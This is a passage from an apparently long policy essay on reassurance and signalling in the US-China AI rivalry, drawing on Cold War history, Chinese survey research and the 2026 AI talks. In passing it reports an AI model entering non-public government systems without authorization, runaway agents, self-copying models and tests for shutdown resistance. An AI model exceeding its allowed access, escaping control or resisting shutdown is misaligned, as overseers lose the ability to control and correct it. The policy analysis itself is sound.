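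The speech did not persuade President-elect George H. W. Bush's advisers either. Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, later described it as largely rhetorical and feared that an early summit would tempt the West to relax. The skeptics had some grounds for doubt, since Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still outnumber NATO's after the cuts, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. Some officials also suspected a scheme to separate West Germany from the United States. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Italian officials complained that a fading Soviet threat would make it harder to keep up defense spending.

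Bush's team changed its mind during 1989, as Poland and then other Soviet allies replaced their communist governments and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Bayes' rule helps explain why this persuaded people whom the speech had not. A hostile government might give up tanks to win Western goodwill, but it would be very unlikely to give up the territory they were there to hold. Suppose an adviser was 80 percent sure that Moscow was still hostile, and thought that 60 percent of benign Soviet governments would announce the tank cuts, but so would 40 percent of hostile ones hoping to divide NATO. The announcement would lower the adviser's suspicion only to 73 percent. If the adviser also thought that half of benign governments but only 5 percent of hostile ones would then let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, seeing that happen would lower it to 21 percent.

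Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, compared when American leaders changed their views with when the Soviets acted, and reached a different conclusion. The leaders' views followed changes inside the Soviet Union most closely. Those who mattered most decided the Cold War was ending once they thought Gorbachev believed in liberal ideas and new institutions would probably protect those ideas. Military cuts and Soviet weakness fitted the timing less well. The method works less well for 1988 and 1989, though, because elections, troop cuts and retreats abroad all came within months of each other.

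### Trust or decline

Kydd (2000) applied his theory of costly signals to Gorbachev. On that theory, small gestures like the moratorium should fail and larger sacrifices like the retreats from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe should succeed, which is roughly what happened. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, similarly argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust.

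Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) put more weight on material pressure. They argued that scholars had written dozens of elaborate accounts of how ideas ended the Cold War but had given too little attention to economic decline. The Soviet economy was falling behind while the government paid for a huge army and supported its allies. A leader whose aims hadn't changed might have cut the same forces because he couldn't afford them.

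This objection weakens Kydd's account. If decline would have forced any Soviet leader to make cuts, a hostile leader was almost as likely to make them as a benign one, so the cuts revealed little about intentions. MacEachin had predicted on economic grounds that Gorbachev would have to spend a smaller share of Soviet resources on the military. American officials might have relaxed simply because their rival was getting weaker.

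But decline doesn't explain the choices Gorbachev made. He could have saved money by negotiating equal cuts, as American intelligence expected, or by using a smaller army to hold Eastern Europe. Poor governments often fight hard to keep what they have. Most plausibly, decline gave Gorbachev a reason to retreat, and the way he retreated convinced the Americans that he didn't plan to come back. Decline also made it safer for them to believe him, which matters most when applying the case to AI.

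### From tanks to AI models

NATO could count the Soviet tanks that left Hungary, and a division that had gone home could not quickly return to attack. China can likewise estimate the size of American data centers, but an operator could switch the models inside from drug research to military planning within minutes. The uses of AI that China most fears are therefore hard to verify from outside, as the work in Soviet germ laboratories was.

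Gorbachev made genuine cuts to his tank forces while the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons program throughout his time in power. In 1986, with international inspections in prospect, the Politburo began setting deadlines for destroying the stocks, but the military repeatedly won extensions and the advanced research continued. When Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev in 1990, after a senior scientist had defected, he denied everything. The tank cuts were therefore not reliable evidence of what Soviet laboratories were doing. In the same way, an American concession on chips might not reassure China about a secret weapons program.

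The United States is also in the opposite position from Gorbachev's Soviet Union. It leads in AI, so nobody could dismiss a large American concession as something Washington could no longer afford. That would make the concession better evidence of good intentions than the Soviet cuts were. But a leading power has fewer reasons to make such a concession, and the country would remain dangerous afterward. In the two cases where Washington offered reassurance, it gave up little that it valued.

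Freeman lists other conditions that helped the Cold War superpowers and are missing today. The two countries had roughly equal nuclear forces, the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both, and for a time they shared a fear of China.

The largest difference is in how easily each country could recover from misplaced trust. If Bush had been wrong to trust Gorbachev in 1989, the United States could have rebuilt its defenses against a hostile country that was growing weaker each year. If China wrongly trusts the United States while American AI is improving quickly, it may find out too late to respond. To work like the tank cuts, an American concession would have to remove something China can count, and Washington would have to make it while China could still recover from being deceived.

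## What Chinese beliefs about hegemony do to American signals

Chinese official language often treats hegemony as part of America's nature, which encourages Chinese leaders to see the United States that way. Even a concession that China could count, as NATO counted Gorbachev's tanks, might not reassure leaders who already hold this view.

The Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan*, contains *ba*, a title for lords who dominated neighboring states more than two thousand years ago. The philosopher Mencius wrote that a *ba* uses force while pretending to be benevolent. The Communist Party added the theory that hegemony comes from a country's economic system. In a speech to the United Nations in April 1974, Deng Xiaoping defined a superpower as an imperialist country that controls or plunders others and strives for world hegemony. He said that a large socialist country would inevitably become a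 superpower if it restored capitalism. On this theory, an American president's good intentions make little difference.

Later official texts are less consistent. In February 2023 China's foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which sorts American conduct into political, military, economic, technological and cultural hegemony. It ends by telling the United States to give up its hegemonic practices, which implies that it could. In the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, the two governments had declared that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region. A new American promise not to seek it through AI would therefore resemble one that Chinese officials think Washington has already broken.

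Someone who believes that hegemony is in America's nature can explain a concession as a tactic, in which Washington gives up something small so that China will relax, or as a sign that Washington is too weak to keep what it is giving up. An observer who suspects a tactic will stay on guard, while one who sees weakness may push harder, in which case the United States would have done better to offer nothing. Even someone who applied Bayes' rule, starting out 99 percent sure that Washington seeks dominance, would still be 94 percent sure after a step that a restrained government was six times as likely to take as one seeking dominance.

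### Fitting new evidence to an old image

None of this is unique to China. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis examined how one government's image of another affects what it infers about the other's intentions. He argued that people tend to fit new information to the image they already have, so they see an ambiguous act as confirming it and find some special explanation for an act that contradicts it. China-US Focus's *Strategic Perceptions and Misperceptions in the South China Sea* (2016) applies this framework to China and its rivals.

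The political scientist Ole Holsti found this pattern in John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Dulles attributed Soviet hostility to the nature of communism and Soviet concessions to weakness. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, he replied that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. A few years later, the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner visited the Soviet Union and noticed that the Soviet picture of Americans was distorted in much the same way as the American picture of Soviet citizens. He called this a mirror image, according to *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a study for the US Army War College.

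Research on culture suggests that Chinese observers may be less prone to this mistake than Americans. Abbe reports that Americans tend to explain what people do by their fixed character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes, including circumstances. If so, the Chinese belief that America is hegemonic by nature probably comes more from political doctrine and recent history than from habits of thought.

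But experiments by Chi-yue Chiu and colleagues, which Abbe also describes, found that people who wanted a quick, definite answer relied on the kind of explanation their culture preferred. Americans pointed to the character of individuals, and Chinese participants pointed to the character of groups. "The Americans are hegemonic" is a judgment about a group, so Chinese officials may find it most tempting in a crisis, when they are tired and short of time.

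China's leaders would probably discuss any American concession in small groups, but that may not help either. In a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve, Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues (2025) found that groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when new information arrived. An earlier set of experiments showed that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases, including reactive devaluation, or thinking less of an offer because a rival made it. The 2025 experiment concerned willingness to fight, though, and people may judge signals of restraint differently.

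### What happens when people imagine the other side's view

Diplomats often recommend seeing a dispute through the rival's eyes. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this advice in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using 2016 surveys in China and the United States. Respondents considered a conflict in either the South China Sea or Hawaii, so each country's public judged confrontations both near home and near its rival. The researchers asked some respondents to think first about how the other side saw the situation.

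Both publics said that their own country was acting defensively and the other offensively, as the theory of the security dilemma predicts. The gap was much wider in China, where respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones. Imagining the other side's view made Americans more willing to answer a Chinese step back with one of their own. But Chinese respondents took an American step back as a sign of weakness, and those who had imagined the American view were more inclined to escalate in response.

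A person who believes a rival is hostile will imagine hostile thoughts when trying to think like that rival. Abbe describes a game in which students in China's Zhejiang province decided how much money to send to a partner. Thinking about the partner's perspective made them send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. American officials who call AI a race that one country has to win may therefore be creating conditions in which efforts at mutual understanding do harm.

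By contrast, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reuses data from experiments in both countries, found that perspective taking reduced the desire to escalate. It also found that nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently, especially among people who thought the other side's motives were hostile. Opposite effects in two countries can partly cancel out in a combined analysis, which might explain some of the difference in findings.

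Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, looked for other ways to reduce the sense of threat. They ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and asked respondents to consider one of four things that scholars expect to calm a security dilemma:

- that people can tell offensive forces from defensive ones
- that the two economies depend on each other
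- that both countries have nuclear weapons
- that each side's fear feeds the other's

None of these reminders easily reduced the sense of threat. The results for the first two are discouraging for American policy, because disclosure about military AI is supposed to make defensive purposes easier to recognize, and chip sales are supposed to preserve economic ties. However, reading a reminder in a survey is much less persuasive than watching a rival give something up. Bell and Quek's results show that arguments are unlikely to change minds, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of real concessions.

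Ordinary citizens also don't decide how China responds to American signals. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that tested both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the difference between the two. This makes the surveys a better guide to officials than they might seem, but senior Chinese leaders see intelligence and face political pressures that no survey reproduces.

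American officials know that concessions can look weak, so they stress American strength, but this can give suspicious Chinese readers more evidence that the United States wants to dominate. Around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interpreted this as a show of confidence, as Bessent presumably intended. But it also noted his plan to put "U.S. values" into AI rules and spread them around the world, which it took as a sign of a larger ambition to set global norms. It described Washington's approval of some chip sales as a compromise, not a softening.

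### How common the suspicion is

Most people in China think the United States is trying to hold their country back. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), by CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025. About 79 percent agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise. Only 13 percent thought it wanted healthy competition, and 15 percent cooperation for shared prosperity.

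Containment in this sense is closer to denial than to dominance, so the figure doesn't show that 79 percent of Chinese people fear for their country's survival. When CISS asked how much various dangers threatened China, a technological blockade scored 3.28 out of 5, while uncontrolled general or super AI scored 2.86. The public, at least, seems to worry more about being cut off from technology than about uncontrolled AI.

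The survey also included a small experiment in which some respondents read a news report about trade between the two countries before rating the United States out of 100.

| What respondents read first | Average rating of the United States |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.67 |
| A negative report | 35.27 |
| A positive report | 48.05 |
| A neutral report | 49.82 |

A single report moved the average by five to nine points, so at least some of the hostility is fairly shallow. The neutral report did as well as the positive one, which suggests that Washington may not gain much from praising its own goodwill. But the effect might fade within days, and Beijing has great influence over what its citizens read. About 80 percent of respondents said they learned about other countries from news media. Chinese officials could let an American concession improve public feeling or limit how many people heard of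 it.

A second project found that suspicion grew during 2025. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, a joint survey with Emory University, reported that 61 percent of respondents saw the United States as a threat to China's national security in July and August, and 73 percent between late October and the end of the year. Most of the later interviews must have come after the Busan trade truce of October 30, so the truce does not seem to have calmed people much. But the first survey was a pilot used to refine the questions, so part of the change may come from the wording.

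In the later survey, 71 percent of respondents also saw shared interests between the two countries in global security, and 68 percent saw them in technological innovation. Evidently, many people who regard the United States as a threat still think China can make deals with it.

The suspicion might not fade as China grows stronger. *The Damocles Delusion* found in experiments in the United States and China that feeling their own state is powerful makes people see more threats, because they rely more on gut feeling and on what they already believe. Over 80 percent of the people CISS surveyed thought China's global influence had been rising.

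### The reaction to Anthropic's Mythos

In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic gave only limited access to Mythos, a new model whose abilities raised fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. An outsider could see this as restraint, since the company could have sold the model more widely.

Officials in Beijing did not see it that way, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who described the reaction in DigiChina's forum that May. At first they suspected that the claims about Mythos might be American hype, or a pretext for denying the technology to China. Later they worried that the abilities were real, and that American companies might develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China while Chinese telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics systems remained exposed.

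Beijing did change its mind about what American AI could do, which suggests that Chinese officials respond to evidence. But both reactions assumed that Washington or American companies wanted to keep China at a disadvantage. The imaginary planner in Beijing, who combined three estimates to reach a 10 percent risk of domination, might have raised the chance that the United States was on course for a decisive advantage from 50 to 60 percent and left the other two estimates unchanged. The total risk would then rise to 12 percent, even though the company could defend its decision as caution.

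Anthropic probably could not have released Mythos in a way that looked better from Beijing. Chinese officials could accuse the company of denying China the technology when it withheld the model, but they could also have called it reckless if it had made the model available to everyone, including American military contractors. China's initial reaction was also fairly reasonable, because AI companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate and Washington has repeatedly widened its controls on technology for China.

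The episode was harder to interpret charitably for anyone who treats an American company's abilities as state power, as the Chinese military analysts who studied AlphaGo did. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when it announced Mythos, but such an analyst would still count the model as an American capability. The analyst may be right, since a government can often obtain what its companies have built. The analyst would also treat a company's boasts as official threats and its caution as official policy, and Washington has little control over either.

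Washington could have tried to reassure China more directly. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, suggested that Washington at least consider extending a "protective umbrella" to China for defensive uses of such models. Chinese companies could then find and repair weaknesses in their own networks before an attack. A government that wanted to keep those networks vulnerable would be unlikely to offer this, so Beijing could learn much more from the offer than from another statement about responsible AI. The offer would also carry risks, because the same models can help attackers find weaknesses, and Chinese operators might distrust an American tool inside their networks.

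### Two Chinese diagnoses of the AI rivalry

Chinese scholars disagree about whether misunderstanding is the problem at all. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that ran the 2025 survey, thinks it is a large part of the problem. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) argues that the AI rivalry has many features of a security dilemma. For example, no global authority makes binding rules for AI, and each country is unsure what the other intends.

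Xiao reports that China sees American controls as an attempt to preserve hegemony. Xiao still recommends that each country state which technologies are too sensitive for cooperation and then stop expanding the list, and that both stop describing their competition as a struggle for existence. These steps would make little sense if American conduct could never change.

According to Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, people in the West often think that rules and transparency can gradually build trust, while China's diplomatic and security culture more commonly treats trust as something two countries need before they cooperate. This complicates the step-by-step approach that Kydd recommends, because Chinese officials might see an American proposal to exchange information as a risk they should take only after trust exists. Xiao considers full strategic trust unrealistic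 for now and would settle for limited cooperation that makes miscalculation less likely.

Qi Haotian of Peking University is less convinced that the two countries are merely frightened of each other. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) writes that their predicament is "not simply a 'security dilemma'", because China and the United States each hope to use AI to shift the military balance in their own favor, not only to preserve the status quo. Qi adds that neither is likely to make concessions on its own initiative. The Chinese public may be split on whether their country should seek global dominance, judging from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*.

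The two diagnoses call for different policies. Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024) distinguishes insecure states, which act out of fear, from greedy ones, which want more than security. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state. A Chinese official who thought the United States was greedy would therefore build up China's forces and treat American reassurance as a distraction. Reassurance might not work even under Xiao's diagnosis. Rosato's *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026) argues that great powers always face a security dilemma and that it almost always leads them to compete.

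If Qi is right, better information cannot end the contest for advantage, because both governments want to win it. But a state can want an advantage without wanting to destroy its rival's nuclear deterrent. Qi warns that AI could help the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear forces, making a disarming strike possible and tempting. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons before it lost them. A believable American commitment not to attempt such a strike would matter a great deal to China, even if the two countries kept competing in other areas.

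### If the suspicion is partly right

Beijing's suspicion may be correct, since official American texts call for dominance in AI. According to Fudan University, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NBC News after Trump's visit to Beijing that the United States had to preserve its areas of dominance. Chinese readers can take these statements seriously without relying on a theory of imperialism.

If the United States does seek dominance, it will probably not send a costly signal, and Chinese observers should remain suspicious. An American campaign that reassured them anyway would deceive them and make China less safe.

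It is less clear how much the American texts prove. They also fit a wish to stay ahead or a policy of denial, and a government might use the word "dominance" to please voters. But it can't reasonably expect a rival to ignore its published strategy and assume it has milder aims.

The better reply is that the United States has no single, settled aim. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, question the common belief that Americans agree about how to compete with China. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reports that more than half of Americans support cooperation and engagement, including a growing number of Republicans. Public opinion does not control AI policy, and 71 percent of Americans still had an unfavorable view of China in 2026, according to a Pew survey cited by Abbe. Still, some officials would probably use a decisive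 lead to coerce China and others would oppose doing so, and nobody yet knows who would be in charge when the United States gained such a lead.

Commitments can affect which side prevails in Washington. For example, a proposed law would make a president consult Congress before a first strike. If it gave opponents of a strike an even chance of stopping one, a planner in Beijing could halve the estimated risk of domination, even if intentions in Washington had not improved.

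Officials who wanted dominance would try to block or weaken such a law, and they might succeed. Either way, Beijing would learn from the fight how much influence these officials had.

Washington would also be easier to believe if it didn't deny seeking an advantage in AI, since its own documents contradict that denial. It could instead say that it intends to stay ahead, promise not to threaten China's ability to retaliate, and accept limits that make that promise hard to break. A Chinese official could believe both statements without changing a long-held opinion of American hegemony.

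## The 2026 AI dialogue and the terms of mutual restraint

A president can defend a promise of restraint more easily at home if China makes one too. In 2026 the two governments resumed talks on AI risks. They had held their first formal talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. American officials raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation objected to American technology restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

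Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Their delegations talked about guardrails for the most powerful models and planned a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting them, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Criminals and terrorists threaten both governments, so they could discuss this without trusting each other much.

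The Beijing summit also produced the formula "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Arms control specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side would gain by striking first, but the presidents use it much more loosely, for the relationship as a whole. In September they added that it would rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reported.

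The next AI talks came just before Xi's state visit to Washington that month. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported beforehand that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". One of these was runaway agents, AI systems that act outside their operators' control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *China and US to Restart AI Safety Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). Trade officials ran the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places them inside the eighth round of economic consultations. Using trade officials was convenient because they already met regularly, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt the work on AI.

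Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the visit. The seventh item sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House text on AI differs only in using the term "super intelligence" and in the timing of the next exchange. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the timing as "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese.

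### What became of the November exchange

On November 10 Bessent described what he expected from Shenzhen. The two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them, Reuters reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Chinese officials also had plans for the meeting. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, that time had been short in September and that the specifics would have to wait for November. The account listed what they might cover:

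- which model behavior counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information
- what happens if one side fails to report

Neither government appears to have announced that this exchange took place. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no separate date for it. On November 24, five days after the presidents met, a caption in Caixin's *The China-US AI Dialogue: What to Discuss Next* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month, though an editor may have repeated the September wording. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. According to a Reuters report in Army Times, the AI result Bessent announced afterward was the loosely worded understanding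 on human involvement in military decisions.

The incident channel is just as vague. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, what would trigger an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that unless the two governments agree on these points, one could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

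The staffing matters because trade officials conducted the September talks, while a company's engineers or a military cyber unit might be the first to notice an AI incident. A finance official who receives an urgent call may not know which military officer to contact. The military memorandum would create a second route, but an accident first handled through one route could quickly involve the other.

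### What an alert can correct

American AI systems have already broken into computer systems without authorization. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. If a similar model got into a Chinese power company's network, the company's engineers would see an intrusion from American computers and might reasonably take it for preparation for war.

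Suppose Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 60 percent. They think Washington would send an alert within hours after 70 percent of accidents, and would send a false one to gain time in 20 percent of attacks. An alert would lower their estimate to 30 percent. If the alert also included instructions for shutting the model down, which perhaps only 5 percent of attackers would send, the estimate would fall to about 10 percent. Chinese engineers could try the instructions at once, so they would not have to trust Washington.

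Silence would be worse if a channel existed, because officials who expected an alert and did not get one would, on the same figures, become 80 percent sure of an attack. Washington can send an alert only if it knows about the accident, so the channel depends on American companies noticing what their models have done and telling the government promptly.

An alert about one incident could convince Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered the intrusion, but Beijing could still believe that Washington meant to dominate China with the next model. A government with that plan would also want to avoid an accidental war, so sending alerts, like pledging human control, would not rule out such a plan.

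### The record of earlier hotlines

The two countries have had crisis lines since 1998, and China has often declined to use them when the United States most wanted to talk. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin did not take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing. American diplomats struggled to reach anyone in Beijing with authority to talk.

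The two defense ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, but China's defense minister refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. China had already suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts in November 2023.

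American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety measure that is most useful when relations are bad. Chinese officials have more often treated contact as something a rival earns by behaving well, which fits Xiao's account of a diplomatic culture that puts trust before cooperation. They may also fear that a reliable line would make American patrols near China's coast seem less risky, and so encourage more of them. And an official who answers before the leadership has settled on a position may say the wrong thing.

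The best case for such contacts comes from October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him that the United States had no such plan. He called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Milley could not prove what he said, but the two men had known each other for years. There was no attack, though it is impossible to know how much the calls helped keep things calm.

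An AI channel may work better than the military hotlines, because a runaway model from one country endangers the other. China would therefore gain from answering an American alert even during a dispute over Taiwan. It is less clear that either government would send an alert about its own failure, since that would be embarrassing.

### Talking about guardrails while opposing them

The United States has sent mixed messages about the dialogue's purpose. In May, Bessent said that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance". In September, Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, Reuters reported. On November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump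 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

In the week of the summit, the United States also announced new limits on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. When asked whether the declaration would affect the coming summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive" circles (Jiemian, *Foreign Ministry: No Closed, Exclusive Circles in AI*, 2026). The presidents were nevertheless warm in person. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug.

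These positions are consistent if Washington wants to prevent accidents without slowing down. But the people in charge have said several times that the dialogue will not lead to the limits on the American buildup that a Chinese official might hope for.

Beijing's position is not especially accommodating either. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), its spokesperson called the dialogue "integral" to strategic stability but repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, much as Chinese diplomats had argued in Geneva. Xi has called for human control, but that commits China to very little until someone defines the term.

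### Small steps that invite a reply

If neither side trusts the other enough for a treaty, one of them can act first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small conciliatory step, says that it is part of a deliberate policy, and carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. It invites the rival to reciprocate but does not specify how. The rival must be able to see that the step has happened, and no step may weaken the state's ability to retaliate. If the rival reciprocates, the state takes a larger step. If the rival tries to exploit the situation, the state resists firmly and then resumes its conciliatory steps.

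Osgood wanted the first state to keep taking conciliatory steps for a while even if its rival did not reciprocate, because he expected a suspicious rival to mistake the first one for a trick. Under strict tit for tat, the state would stop after that first step.

President John F. Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, whether or not he had Osgood in mind. In a speech at American University, he spoke respectfully of the Soviet people and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech. Within ten days the two governments had signed the agreement for their own hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The United States gave up little at first, because both countries had finished large series of tests the year before. Both had also just been badly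 frightened by the Cuban missile crisis.

Freeman's "reassurance spiral" rests on the same hope, that restraint by one country can lead to restraint by the other, just as fear does in a security dilemma. Xiao advises each country to name its sensitive technologies and then stop adding to the list. That would make a good early step, because the other side could easily see a new entry.

Kydd's model suggests that small steps may not be enough, because a hostile state will also take them to win trust. Suppose 80 percent of restrained governments and 60 percent of dominance-seeking ones would take each of five small steps. If each step were independent evidence, an observer who began 80 percent sure that Washington sought dominance would be 49 percent sure after all five. But a deceiver that has taken the first step will probably continue. If 90 percent of such governments would take each later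 step, compared with 95 percent of restrained ones, the observer would still be 71 percent sure after all five. So the later steps have to involve a large enough sacrifice that a deceiver would stop.

### One sequence, and where it would stop

Washington could start by supplying the missing details of the incident channel. It would name the office on duty, publish a threshold for using the channel, such as a model entering computers in the other country without permission, and begin sending a weekly test message. It would invite Beijing to name its own office within two months. Both sides could probably do this, though each would leave out accidents in its secret military programs.

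The second step would be the exchange of testing practices that Bessent promised. American evaluators would describe how they check whether a model resists being shut down or can break into a network, and Chinese evaluators would do the same. Washington would not hand over results for unreleased models, because they would show China how far ahead the United States was. Beijing would worry that such results would show how far behind it was. In the Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri wants the governments to go on to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would turn the exchange of information into something like common rules, which Trump has said he opposes.

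Third, Washington would promise 90 days' notice of new chip restrictions, except in cases of proven smuggling, and invite China to promise the same for rare earths. Both governments would give up sudden restrictions, a form of pressure they favor. American officials would balk if Congress demanded a quick response to a scandal, as it did in November 2026, and Chinese officials would balk if they thought the smuggling exception covered every restriction. A breach by either side would be visible the same day.

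In the fourth step, each side would promise to keep its hackers and AI agents out of the systems that command the other's nuclear forces and warn of an attack. This would matter greatly to a Chinese planner who feared a disarming strike. Both intelligence services would resist because they want to know what happens inside those systems, but an intruder who is only listening looks much like one preparing sabotage. The two sides could also promise not to attack each other's AI industries, as Mazarr of RAND proposes. Beijing might reject this second promise because it would give up a way to halt an American bid for dominance.

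The fifth step would limit computing power, but the two sides would want incompatible limits. Beijing would refuse a freeze at present levels, which would preserve the large American lead and prevent China from catching up. If the limit were an equal ceiling somewhat above China's present level, the United States would have to stop building while China continued, so Washington would refuse. A ceiling well above both countries' present levels would be easier to accept but would restrain neither for years. Any of these limits would also require giving inspectors access to data centers, which neither government wants to do.

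The sequence would therefore probably stall at the fourth step. Before then, the governments could agree on a contingency plan that takes effect only in a specified emergency. For example, each government might promise to do three things if a model copied itself beyond its developer's control: share what the government knows within 24 hours, help shut down the copies, and not retaliate for damage they do in the meantime. Governments have less reason to resist such a plan because they hope never to use it. But it could fail the first time it was needed, because the harmed government would be angry and the responsible one would want to hide the damage.

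### Restraint that rests on a threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. Those rivals might begin by spying on it, then quietly corrupt its training runs, then openly hack its data centers or power supply, and finally bomb them. Because each state expects this, none should make the bid. The three think this already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make the ladder of escalation clear, build data centers away from cities, and open projects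 to some form of inspection.

This approach is attractive because Beijing would not have to trust American intentions, only believe that American data centers could be sabotaged. That belief may not hold, because American companies can move work between many sites and are improving their defenses. The power-shift problem also applies, since a threat that deters the United States today might not do so once American AI could defeat the saboteurs.

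The trigger for an attack is also hard to define. Unlike a nuclear launch, a model that does somewhat more of its own research each month gives no obvious signal. A government might strike too early out of nervousness, or never strike because it keeps waiting for clearer evidence.

Even a threat that everyone believes can fail without an assurance that compliance will prevent the attack. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed much of the theory of deterrence, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a warning to stop or be shot works only if the person who stops won't be shot. Suppose Washington would gain 50 by completing a project and lose 20 if China sabotaged it, and that sabotage would succeed 80 percent of the time. Going ahead would be worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 20, or −6. If Washington could count on China to leave it alone after it stopped, stopping would be worth 0 and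 would be the better choice. If China might attack anyway with probability r, stopping would be worth −20r, so Washington should stop only if r is below 30 percent. Above that, finishing the project would be better.

Deterrence by sabotage requires reassurance in both directions, although it was meant to work without any. China would have to convince Washington that it could tell a stopped project from a hidden one, that it would not attack a stopped project as a precaution, and that it would not use the pause to run its own project. The first depends on verification, which is not ready. The other two are promises of restraint from a suspicious rival, and they have the same difficulties as American promises. The experiment by Cebul and colleagues suggests a further complication, because military superiority made a threat more believable but the accompanying assurance less believable.

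### Selling a concession at home

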